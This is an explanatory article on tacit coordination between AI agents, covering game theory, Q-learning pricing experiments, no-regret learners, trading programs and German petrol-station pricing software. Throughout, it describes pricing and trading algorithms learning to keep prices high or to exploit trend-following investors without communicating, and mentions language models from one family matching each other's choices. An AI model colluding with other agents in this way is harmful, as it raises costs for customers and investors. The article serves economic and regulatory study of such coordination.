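# Tacit coordination between AI agents with different objectives

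## What tacit coordination is and what can hold it together

Tacit coordination is when agents with their own goals adjust their behaviour to one another for mutual benefit, without making an agreement or exchanging messages. Economists know it best from firms that keep prices high although their managers never meet to fix them. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to raise its own score, such as profit or reward. Firms increasingly let such programs set prices, and the programs of rival firms then react to one another without anybody watching.

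Two booksellers' programs did so on Amazon in the spring of 2011. A researcher in the laboratory of the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 work on developmental biology that had gone out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he followed the two prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Over a full round the two factors multiply:

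0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each round therefore raised both prices by nearly 27%, and they doubled about every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed the problem, and bordeebook's rule then set its price at $134.97. Under the same two rules, prices would have taken about 51 rounds to return to the peak.

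Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they produced absurd prices. A seller who has the book and wants to be the cheapest will price it just below the rival's copy. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and relied on its good customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy a copy elsewhere, so it would have needed to charge more than the other seller. With two such rules, the price rises without limit if the product of the factors is above 1 and falls towards zero if it is below 1. Here it would have fallen if bordeebook's markup had been under 0.17%.

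The episode meets half the definition of tacit coordination. Each program used the other's output as input, and the prices rose together without any agreement. But the definition also requires mutual benefit, and nothing suggests that either seller made money from the episode.

### What counts as tacit coordination

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives the standard account. It uses "tacit collusion" for conduct that earns firms more than normal competitive profits and need not involve any communication between them. It adds that "tacit coordination" might be the better legal term, since there may be no collusion in the legal sense. Both terms are useful, because tacit collusion is one kind of tacit coordination, the kind between competitors at the expense of a third party, usually the customer. Two drivers who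 let each other through at a junction also coordinate tacitly, and nobody is worse off.

Explicit agreement, shared ownership and coincidence can all look like tacit coordination from outside. Under an explicit agreement, such as a cartel, the parties have told each other what they will do. Under shared ownership, two programs may post matching prices because one company runs both and cares only about their combined profit, so there are no separate goals to reconcile. Coincidence needs no link between the parties. Two ice-cream sellers who both raise their prices in a heatwave may each be responding to the weather, and each would have done the same without the other. In tacit coordination, one agent's actions change which action is best for the other.

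Economists measure that dependence against the *Nash equilibrium*: a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In a market that opens only once, the Nash equilibrium price or profit is the competitive benchmark. The monopoly benchmark is the price or profit that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. A *collusion index* places the actual result between the two:

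(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each seller would earn 6 under competition and 10 under monopoly pricing, and actually earns 9, the index is 3/4, on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is full monopoly. Because the index measures only the outcome, a high figure doesn't show what caused it. Two programs that are bad at finding the competitive price could score as high as two that punish each other's price cuts.

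### Four supports

The best-known support for tacit coordination is *retaliation*, which is possible when agents interact repeatedly. Two firms hold a high price because each knows that if it undercuts the other, the other will cut its price too and the high profits will end. Retaliation can also have a single target. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the European case Compagnie Maritime Belge, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head against one company's vessels. A program can retaliate without an explicit rule to punish. If it answers low prices with low prices, the undercutter still loses money. Retaliation fails to support coordination when an agent cares little about the future or when its undercutting goes unseen.

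A different support lies in demand itself. Actions are *strategic complements* when more of one agent's action makes more of the other's action pay better. Prices usually have this property: if the café across the road charges more, some of its customers cross over, and the café on this side can charge more as well. In the pricing model of Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a seller's demand is

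a − b × (own price) + d × (rival's price)

with b larger than d, so that customers respond more to a seller's own price than to its rival's. Put in a = 14, b = 2, d = 1 and a unit cost of 2. A seller's most profitable price then works out at (18 + rival's price) ÷ 4. When the rival charges more, it pays to charge more, but only by a quarter of the rise. Suppose one seller starts at 10 and the two then take turns to answer each other with the most profitable price. The answers run 7, 6.25, 6.06 and settle at 6, which is the Nash equilibrium. (The booksellers' rules multiplied every rise by 1.27 and so never settled.)

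When prices are strategic complements, one seller's price rise leads the other to raise its price too, but the increases die out unless something holds one of the prices fixed. If one seller in this example commits to a price of 6.29, the other's best response is to follow with 6.07. The committed seller then earns 32.1 and the follower earns 33.2, compared with 32 each at the equilibrium. Both gain without either making a threat, though the gains here are small and most go to the follower. The gains disappear as soon as the committed seller starts adjusting its price again.

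Agents can also take *complementary roles*, where one acts and the other holds back. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two cars that face each other and both want to turn. Either can go first as long as the other stops. The paper also reports tests of people on a game with the same structure, in which two players who cannot communicate decide each round whether to press a button. If exactly one presses, that player gets 7 points on average and the other gets 3. If neither presses, both get 1, and if both press, both get nothing. Once it is clear who presses, the pattern holds without any threat because neither player gains by changing alone. The presser would drop from 7 to 1, and the other from 3 to 0.

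Choosing roles is difficult because every player would rather have the 7. Each player had a colour, and a coloured die was rolled before every round. A pair could settle on pressing when their own colour came up, pressing when the other's colour came up, or taking turns, and all three would work equally well. Le Pargneux and colleagues propose that people watch what their partner has done so far and take the role that completes it. A model based on this assumption reproduced 67.0% of choices in their first experiment, compared with 61.5% for a model of trial-and-error learning. But it was the best fit for only 36 of 118 participants on one standard criterion, so many people were doing something else. The equivalent among sellers is market division, where one firm sells only in the north of a city and the other only in the south.

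The last support is *similarity* of design or learning. Two shops that license the same pricing program and give it the same sales data will tend to arrive at the same price, even if neither copy can see the other's price. Whatever leads one copy to change its price tends to lead the other to do the same at the same time, so neither shop profits from being the only one to undercut. Learning programs that don't share code can also become linked, through statistical coupling, if their experiments happen to coincide and their estimates then move together. Similarity differs from coincidence only in the payoffs, since each shop's price is worth more to it because the other charges the same. This support may disappear if one shop changes its software.

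These supports often work together. Retaliation is the one for which economists have an exact condition.

### How much patience retaliation needs

Suppose two sellers keep to a high, coordinated price. Each earns C per period while the pattern lasts, and would earn N per period under ordinary competition. A seller that deviates, by undercutting while the other still charges the high price, earns D in that period. D is larger than C, which is larger than N. Suppose also that retaliation is permanent, so that after one deviation both sellers price competitively forever.

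How a seller weighs the future enters through the *discount factor* δ, a number from 0 to 1. It is the weight the seller puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Profit two periods away counts δ², and so on. Sticking to the pattern is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C ÷ (1 − δ)

Deviating brings D once and N ever after:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN ÷ (1 − δ)

The seller has no reason to deviate if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns that condition into C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and collecting the terms in δ gives

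δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

The right-hand side is the *critical discount factor*, the lowest level of patience at which the threat of retaliation makes cheating unprofitable. Its numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and its denominator is the drop in profit from the cheating period to the price war.

If a seller earns 15 by deviating, 10 by coordinating and 6 by competing, the critical discount factor is 5/9, or about 0.56. At δ = 0.5, coordinating is worth 20 and deviating is worth 21, so the seller undercuts. At δ = 0.6, coordinating is worth 25 and deviating is worth 24, so the price holds.

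Keppo and colleagues prove that in their model the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises with the price the sellers aim for, so modest collusion is easier to sustain than the full monopoly price. In the market above, the competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. If a deviator drops to the competitive price, sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.25 to hold a price of 7 and at least 0.5 to hold 8.

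Tacit collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. Ivaldi and colleagues consider n firms that sell an identical product at the same cost. A firm that keeps to the collusive price gets 1/n of the collusive profit each period. A firm that slightly undercuts that price gets all of the profit for one period, then none in the price war that follows. Collusion is therefore sustainable only if firms value next period's profit at least 1 − 1/n times as much as this period's. That threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

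Poor sight of the rival also raises the bar. If a deviation comes to light only with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues show that the threshold becomes

(D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ(C − N))

With the same profits of 15, 10 and 6, an agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.71 to have no incentive to cheat if its rival detects cheating half the time, and at least 0.83 if the rival detects it a quarter of the time.

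These thresholds are easy to meet if periods are short and δ reflects only interest. At 5% a year, a program that reprices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999 from one day to the next, so almost any pair of pricing programs would meet them. But a program's discount factor is a setting that need not follow the interest rate, so a program that maximises only today's profit has a discount factor of zero.

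Firms can also retaliate with a temporary price war that pushes profits below the normal level, which can deter deviation more than a permanent return to competition. Ivaldi and colleagues say that any such threat must impose a loss large enough to deter, and that carrying it out after a deviation must be in the firms' own interest. Returning to ordinary competition easily meets the second condition, since each firm is then doing the best it can against the other. A ruinous price war also hurts the firm that punishes, so that firm must have a longer-run reason to carry it out.

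### The folk theorem and the question it leaves open

Threats of this kind can sustain nearly any outcome. This result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists suspected it in the 1950s before anyone had proved it. Robert Aumann gave a general statement and proof in 1959. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains the theorem with the prisoners' dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When the game is played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

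When the game is repeated forever, it has many Nash equilibria. Every pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the four outcomes can produce is the result of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least 1, the amount a player can secure alone by always defecting. Equilibrium outcomes therefore include cooperation in every round, for 2 each, and permanent defection. They also include an arrangement in which one player always cooperates while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. Their averages are then 1 and 2.5, so the second player takes all the gains and the first does no better than if the two had never cooperated. Aumann's version applies to players who care only about the long-run average. James Friedman in 1971, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in 1986, proved related results for players who discount the future but are patient enough.

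The folk theorem shows that patient sellers can sustain high prices, but also low prices and most prices in between. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory identifies an industry's possible equilibria but does not predict which one will emerge. The theory also assumes that the players are already in an equilibrium, which a program that starts with no knowledge and learns from experience may never reach.

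*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) tries to close that gap by studying the learning process directly. Its agents hold beliefs about how their opponents play and respond almost optimally to those beliefs. From time to time, an agent tests its beliefs against what it has observed. If they fail, it draws new ones at random. If they pass, it usually keeps them, and the higher its payoff, the less likely it is to draw new ones. The probability of doing so is a small number ξ raised to a power that grows with the payoff. If ξ is 0.01, an agent with a power of 1 draws new beliefs after about one in a hundred passed tests, and an agent with a power of 2 after about one in ten thousand.

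The worst-off agent is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement. As ξ shrinks and errors in testing vanish, the agents spend almost all their time in the arrangements where the worst-off agent does best, and Wang and Wu prove that these are approximate equilibria. When the agents are firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, such arrangements give every firm more than the competitive profit, even though nobody programmed the firms to maximise joint profit. The collusion index is above zero, and for identical firms it can be arbitrarily close to 1.

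Wang and Wu's conclusion that collusion is "inevitable" depends heavily on their conditions. The firms must be patient, remember enough of the past and monitor one another accurately, and all of them must use this particular family of learning rules with suitable settings. The theorem is also about the very long run. Still, it shows that ordinary-looking learning can select the collusive equilibria from the many that the folk theorem allows. Experiments and market data are needed to find out whether the programs firms actually use do the same.

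### Focal points

Agents can also settle on one equilibrium among many because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a *focal point* in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked pairs of people to each name a positive whole number, with a prize if the two numbers matched. Every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and the payoffs don't favour any one of them. Most people chose 1, which stands out as the smallest.

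Thomas Schelling's most famous question was where two people should meet in New York if they had no way to arrange a place. In *Thomas Schelling* (2005), an interview with Aaron Steelman for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he said that many of the students he asked in the 1950s chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. Most New England colleges then admitted only men or only women, so couples met in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. When he asked students again decades later, they almost never gave that answer. The station was still there, but it was no longer the obvious choice because students had lost the habit of meeting at it.

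The idea had come to him on a drive across the country with two college friends. In San Antonio a police officer made him move the car while one friend was out buying food, and it took them a while to find each other. The three then spent an afternoon separately working out where they should meet if they got separated in another city. All three chose the main post office. Each had left his mother a list of cities where he would collect his mail, and the mail went to the main post office.

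A focal point thus depends on what the agents have in common, so it can't be identified from a description of the game alone. Programs may share a good deal through their code or training data. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that language models from one family match one another's choices more often than a mixed group does. For sellers, a round number or last year's price can be a focal point. Ivaldi and colleagues expect focal points to be harder to find as the number of firms grows, particularly when the firms differ, because a price or a division of the market that looks obvious to one firm may not look obvious to the rest.

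## Trial-and-error pricing programs that settle on high prices

The programs in the best-known pricing experiments are much simpler than Wang and Wu's agents. They start with no knowledge of the market, treat the rival's price as part of their environment, and improve by trial and error. Most of them use *Q-learning*, a method the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989.

### How Q-learning works

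A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or *state*, and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted profit the program will earn from then on if it takes that action in that state and then continues with the best actions it has found.

In each period the program looks up the row for its current state and usually takes the action with the highest number. It then observes its profit and its new state, and corrects the cell it has just used:

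new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the new state)

Here δ is the discount factor, and α, the *learning rate*, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose a cell holds 100, the program earns 12, and the highest number in its new row is 95. With δ = 0.9, this experience implies that the action is worth 12 + 0.9 × 95 = 97.5. With α = 0.1, the cell moves a tenth of the way there, from 100 to 99.75. No other cell changes, which is why Q-learning is slow.

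If a program always chose the price with the highest estimate, one bad early estimate could make it miss a good price forever, so the program has to explore. In the simplest version, it picks a price at random some fraction of the time, and that fraction is the *exploration rate*. Exploring costs money in the short run, and one program's random prices also make it harder for the other program to learn.

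Q-learning is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to find the best policy for a single learner in a world with fixed rules. That guarantee doesn't hold for two learners, because each is part of the other's surroundings and keeps changing. Researchers therefore have to run two such programs together to find out what prices they reach.

### Two programs and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied trial-and-error pricing programs in a simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms with equal costs sell slightly different products. The cheaper product attracts more customers but not all of them, and some customers buy neither. In every period the two programs simultaneously choose from 15 prices, which run from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Each program's only input is the two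 prices from the previous period, so its table has 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each state, 3,375 cells. A program's score is its own firm's discounted profit. The programs can't exchange messages, and their code contains no instruction to collude.

The programs choose entirely at random at first and then do so less and less often. In the main experiment, they still chose at random about 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. A session ended once neither program's best action in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, and each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

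Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all of them, and 0.85 in the main experiment. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. In 28% of sessions both programs charged the same price in every period, in 37% they held two different prices, and in the rest prices cycled.

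To test whether retaliation was keeping prices high, the researchers took programs that had settled and forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let it follow its own table again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, a 13% cut, regardless of the size of the undercut. Undercutting reduced the firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and failed to raise it in more than 95% of cases.

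After a small forced price cut, both programs cut further in the next period before their prices recovered, which doesn't look like a system drifting back to its resting point. In that period, the program that had undercut also set a price close to its rival's reduced one, although it could not yet have observed the reduction. Its table had already come to assign low values to high prices after an undercut. Permanent retaliation, the threat behind the critical discount factor, never appeared. Exploring programs eventually undercut by accident, so permanent retaliation would have left them stuck at low prices.

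High profits mostly disappeared when retaliation couldn't work. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16, of which 0.12 could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one.

The pattern weakened with more competitors but did not disappear. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, and it fell below 0.60 when one firm entered and left the market at random. It fell furthest when the researchers paired settled programs with new rivals, dropping from 0.85 to about 0.20 before rising again. Most of what a program had learned therefore worked only with its old rival.

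The learning is also very slow, taking 850,000 periods on average at the middle settings, or about eight years at one price every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But the drop after re-matching shows how much of that training might be lost in a real market.

### Coordination without memory

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, by Banchio and Mantegazza, shows that programs without the memory needed to retaliate may still end up colluding. Each program stores only two numbers, one per action, so it can't tell whether the other program has deviated and can't punish it for doing so.

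In their game, two players have $2 each and decide whether to pay it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, each player gets $3.60 when both pay in and $2.00 when neither does. When only one pays in, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. A player therefore earns $0.20 more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to keep it. Paying in corresponds to holding a high price, and keeping the money to undercutting.

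Banchio and Mantegazza ran pairs of Q-learning programs for 100,000 periods with an exploration rate of 10%. The programs learned to keep their money when g was low, but when g was high they paid in most of the time, with short bouts of keeping it.

A few rounds of updates show why. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that g is 1.8, that the programs count only the current payoff, and that each new estimate is the average of the old one and the latest payoff. The starting estimates are illustrative.

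| Round | Program A | Program B | A's estimates (pay in / keep) | B's estimates (pay in / keep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3.60 / 3.50 | 3.60 / 3.20 |
| 1 | keeps, as a random experiment: 3.80 | pays in: 1.80 | 3.60 / 3.65 | 2.70 / 3.20 |
| 2 | keeps: 2.00 | keeps: 2.00 | 3.60 / 2.83 | 2.70 / 2.60 |
| 3 | pays in: 3.60 | pays in: 3.60 | 3.60 / 2.83 | 3.15 / 2.60 |

After round 1, keeping has the higher estimate in both tables, so both programs keep their money in round 2. The payoff is low, so their estimates for keeping fall. A's estimate for paying in stays at 3.60 because A did not pay in while B was keeping its money, which would have earned A only 1.80. Both programs then return to paying in at the same time, and the high payoff confirms their high estimates for paying in.

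This is statistical coupling, which Banchio and Mantegazza call "spontaneous coupling." The programs experiment independently, but each payoff depends on both actions, so their estimates rise and fall together. Each program ends up comparing what it earns when both pay in with what it earns when both keep. It rarely learns what happens when the two act differently.

More exploration breaks the pattern. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate the exploration rate above which the programs always learn to keep their money:

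1 − √((2 − g) ÷ g)

For g = 1.8, the threshold is 67%, while researchers usually set the rate at 10% or less. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. The proof assumes that updates are small and frequent and that both programs start with the same estimates, but simulations without those assumptions produced similar cycles.

Coupling also ends if the programs learn from actions they did not take. Suppose that after every round each program worked out what the other action would have earned and corrected both estimates. Keeping would earn 0.20 more every time. From the starting estimates in the table, the estimate for keeping would become the higher one after one round for A and after two for B, and it would stay higher. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found the same effect in simulated price competition. Programs that learned only from the prices they charged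 settled on high prices, and learning from the payoffs of other prices restored competition. A real seller can do this only if its model of demand is good enough to work out what those other prices would have earned.

### The dispute over exploration

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, attributes the high prices in such experiments either to programs that learn tit-for-tat, where each copies the other's last move, or to statistical mistakes. Researchers disagree about which explains the result of Calvano and colleagues.

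Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that apparent collusion comes from a lack of exploration, meaning that the programs stop experimenting before they have found out what undercutting can earn. Arnoud den Boer and co-authors have made a similar objection. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) reviews further evidence supporting the critics. Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that the programs punish price rises as well as price cuts, even when they have settled on prices below the competitive level. If so, a price war after a forced cut may be a general reaction to disturbance rather than a penalty for undercutting. Abada and co-authors (2024) found that more advanced algorithms outperform Q-learning and do not collude.

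The high prices in the original experiment are hard to explain simply by too little exploration. The collusion index tended to be highest where exploration was extensive and learning was slow. In the main experiment, random choices alone updated each cell about 20 times on average. Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both programs were already playing the best reply to each other along the path they had settled on, and on average a program lost only 0.2% by not doing so. The programs had therefore not missed an obvious opportunity to gain by undercutting.

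The critics still have a point about the rest of the table, because the programs very rarely played optimally in every state, including those they no longer visited. A rival's price war can make undercutting unprofitable even if the table values that produce it are partly left over from early, noisy learning. The tests show that the high price is stable once the programs have settled, but they give less evidence of why the programs learned to punish.

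In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues also respond to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, attributing the difference to whether programs explore at random or mechanically. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, even if they update their estimates only for the price they charged.

Lack of memory alone doesn't determine whether programs cooperate. Programs without memory earned little in Calvano's study but cooperated most of the time in Banchio and Mantegazza's. The experiments also differed in several other ways. Calvano's programs had 15 prices and explored less over time, while Banchio and Mantegazza's had two actions and explored at a constant rate.

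Part of the disagreement is about the word "collusion". Calvano and colleagues reserve it for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Banchio and Mantegazza think it also applies to a mechanism that systematically keeps prices high. Courts look for evidence of an agreement, such as acts against a firm's own interest or efforts to communicate. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies simple learners in a repeated prisoners' dilemma. Their outcomes look coordinated even though many of these signs are absent.

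Varying when programs reprice helps to separate coupling from retaliation. Most experiments make both programs reprice at the same moment or take strict turns. Conjeaud and colleagues instead let each program reprice at random times, and varied the probability that the other would reprice at the same moment. When programs without memory rarely repriced together, their high prices disappeared, because their estimates no longer moved in step. Programs that could see the rival's current price kept prices high almost regardless of timing. Programs that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update needed frequent simultaneous repricing to keep prices high. So coupling depends on simultaneous repricing, but retaliation can survive without it if each program can see the other's price clearly.

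### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, proves that a regulator can't prevent high prices just by requiring programs that learn well and make no threats. Quanta Magazine covered the result for a general audience in October 2025, in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*.

One seller in the model, the learner, commits to a *no-regret* algorithm, which over a long run earns on average at least about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. Quanta Magazine illustrates regret with rock-paper-scissors, where a player whose opponent played rock more than half the time regrets not having played paper in every round. The other seller picks each price at random from a fixed distribution, so it never reacts to the learner's prices and can't threaten to punish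 them.

A simple case shows how prices rise. Suppose prices run from 0 to 1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets the whole market. The competitive price is then close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose also that the unresponsive seller picks every price with equal probability. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale whenever the other price is higher, which has probability 1 − p. It earns p × (1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner moves to that price and earns 0.25. The unresponsive seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Customers pay 0.375 on average instead of close to 0.

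Both sellers gain, and a better-chosen distribution raises prices further. The general theorems guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but numerical work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggests the fraction is at least 0.74. They also consider a learner with a stronger property, *no swap regret*, meaning it could not have done better by replacing every use of one price with another. Against such a learner, some fixed distribution gives an approximate equilibrium, in which neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching algorithms.

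The high price depends on commitment, as it did in the earlier linear-demand example, where one seller fixed its price. If the unresponsive seller undercut all the time instead, the learner would adapt by lowering its own price. The learner's code contains no explicit threat, but this ordinary adjustment makes constant undercutting unattractive.

This pattern ends if the unresponsive seller also adopts a no-swap-regret algorithm. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Hartline of Northwestern University and two graduate students showed in 2024 that two such algorithms arrive at competitive prices. Hartline would ban all other pricing algorithms. He also denies that the new result is collusion, because collusion requires two parties who can each refuse. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, doubts that regulators can easily prohibit the unresponsive seller's strategy, because using an unsophisticated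 strategy has never been illegal.

### How far the results depend on the learning rule

The evidence for learned price wars comes mainly from Q-learning programs with memory. These programs show the pattern across a wide range of settings, but Abada and co-authors' findings on more advanced algorithms suggest that it may not extend to every capable learning algorithm.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can occur in any prisoners' dilemma for a broad class of rules that reinforce successful actions, provided the programs update some estimates faster than others. No rule in the class produces coupling if it updates all its estimates at the same speed. They also describe a different route to high prices, found by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in which the programs' experiments coincide. Two identical programs with no randomness always try the same price at the same time, so neither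 observes what it would gain by undercutting the other.

The result without threats depends least on how the programs learn. The learner can use any no-regret algorithm, and the other seller can use any policy that earns at least as much as random pricing. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that in the simplest market, where the cheaper seller makes every sale, prices become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret methods that respond to the rival's average past behaviour.

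### Trading programs

Trading programs have a harder time coordinating than sellers on a website, because they see the market price but usually not who traded. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied AI speculators with private information about what an asset is worth. These traders profit from the gap between the price and the true value. Heavy trading closes that gap, so they earn more together if each trades cautiously.

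Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two routes to this restraint. In the first, price-triggered retaliation, the programs trade cautiously until an unusual price movement suggests that one of them has stopped doing so, and then they trade heavily. In the second, the programs share learning errors that lead them to undervalue aggressive trading in the same way. The first resembles the price wars between Q-learning sellers, except that the trigger is a market price rather than a rival's visible action. The second is closer to coupling, since no program has to detect or punish anything.

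Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four power producers. Each producer's program received data on its own output and profit and the market prices, but not on its rivals' bids. The study tested whether rivals punished a deviation and later stopped punishing it, whether high profits faded when the programs had little memory or gave little weight to future profits, and whether a deviation was profitable at first but lost money later. The results supported tacit collusion in some cases, while in others profits were above the competitive level without clear evidence of collusion.

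Newer work by Dou and Goldstein involves traders with different objectives. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, or trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Speculators try to profit from what they know about an asset, and trend followers from the direction of its price. If several speculators buy, the price rises and trend followers buy too, which raises the value of the speculators' holdings. The trend followers' holdings also gain value for as long as the rise lasts.

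That benefit may not last. If the speculators sell to the trend followers before the price falls back, the trend followers bear the loss. The speculators would then be coordinating at the trend followers' expense, much as sellers in a pricing market coordinate at their customers' expense. The arrangement would fail if these investors stopped following trends. Each speculator would also have a reason to break it, since each would do best by selling just before the others.

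## Pricing software in real markets: German petrol stations and Amazon's Project Nessie

Researchers studying a real market see only prices, and they usually don't know which sellers use pricing software. They can't read a program's table or force it to undercut its rival, as they can in a simulation. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) worked around these limits in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of petrol stations in Germany. It was the first study to measure how the adoption of pricing software affects competition in a real market.

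Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public office, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. Websites, apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. The authorities introduced the system because they worried about tacit collusion and wanted drivers to find cheap petrol easily. But the same data let a station's software follow every rival's price. In terms of Keppo and colleagues' model, the probability of detecting a price cut is close to 1, which makes retaliation easier to sustain.

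Self-learning pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose product many stations adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, report suppliers' claims in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The suppliers say their programs train on past prices, sales and costs, then set prices to maximise profit and learn from the sales that follow. They also say most customers let the programs run without human intervention.

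### How to find the stations that use software

The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from changes in behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to a rival's change, and how strongly its price reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they looked for a *structural break*, the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met that test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market, which suggests that the method was not mainly picking up other changes, such as new managers or roadworks.

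Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because stations choose whether to adopt. An ambitious manager might buy the software and also run the station better in other ways. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the station's brand as an *instrumental variable*, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but has no other effect on its margin. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology at all its stations, and its decision should have little to do with any one station's manager. Headquarters did not announce these decisions, so the researchers used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

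The method attributes to the software only the change in margins that adoption across the brand predicts. Its estimates would be wrong if brands also changed their pricing policy in some other way when they introduced the software. An early draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) therefore tried a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, because cloud-based software depends on it. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

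### Margins rose only where every station adopted

A station's margin is the difference between its pump price and the wholesale price. Clark and Ershov report that adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, it should have helped those stations too.

In local markets with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins did not change if only some of the stations adopted pricing software. If all of them did, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none had, according to Clark and Ershov, who were writing before the paper was published. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a later talk by Ershov, gives the figure as 30%. The paper's early draft equated a 38% rise in two-station markets with 3.2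 cents a litre.

Once every station in a market had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the two-station markets studied in the early draft, the more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one, which makes sense if quick matching had made undercutting unprofitable.

Nobody outside the industry knows which program each station used. If neighbouring stations licensed the same one, the similarity of their pricing software, as well as retaliation, could have raised prices. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software to find out. They also say they know of no direct evidence that any of the petrol brands or software firms behaved anticompetitively.

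### The delay before margins rose

According to the early draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. If the software had a built-in rule for keeping prices high, margins should have risen almost at once, so the delay suggests that the programs had to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

But the programs in the best-known simulations learn far too slowly to fit this explanation. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that German petrol prices changed about once an hour on average. At that pace, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, which needed about a million periods to learn, would take more than a century.

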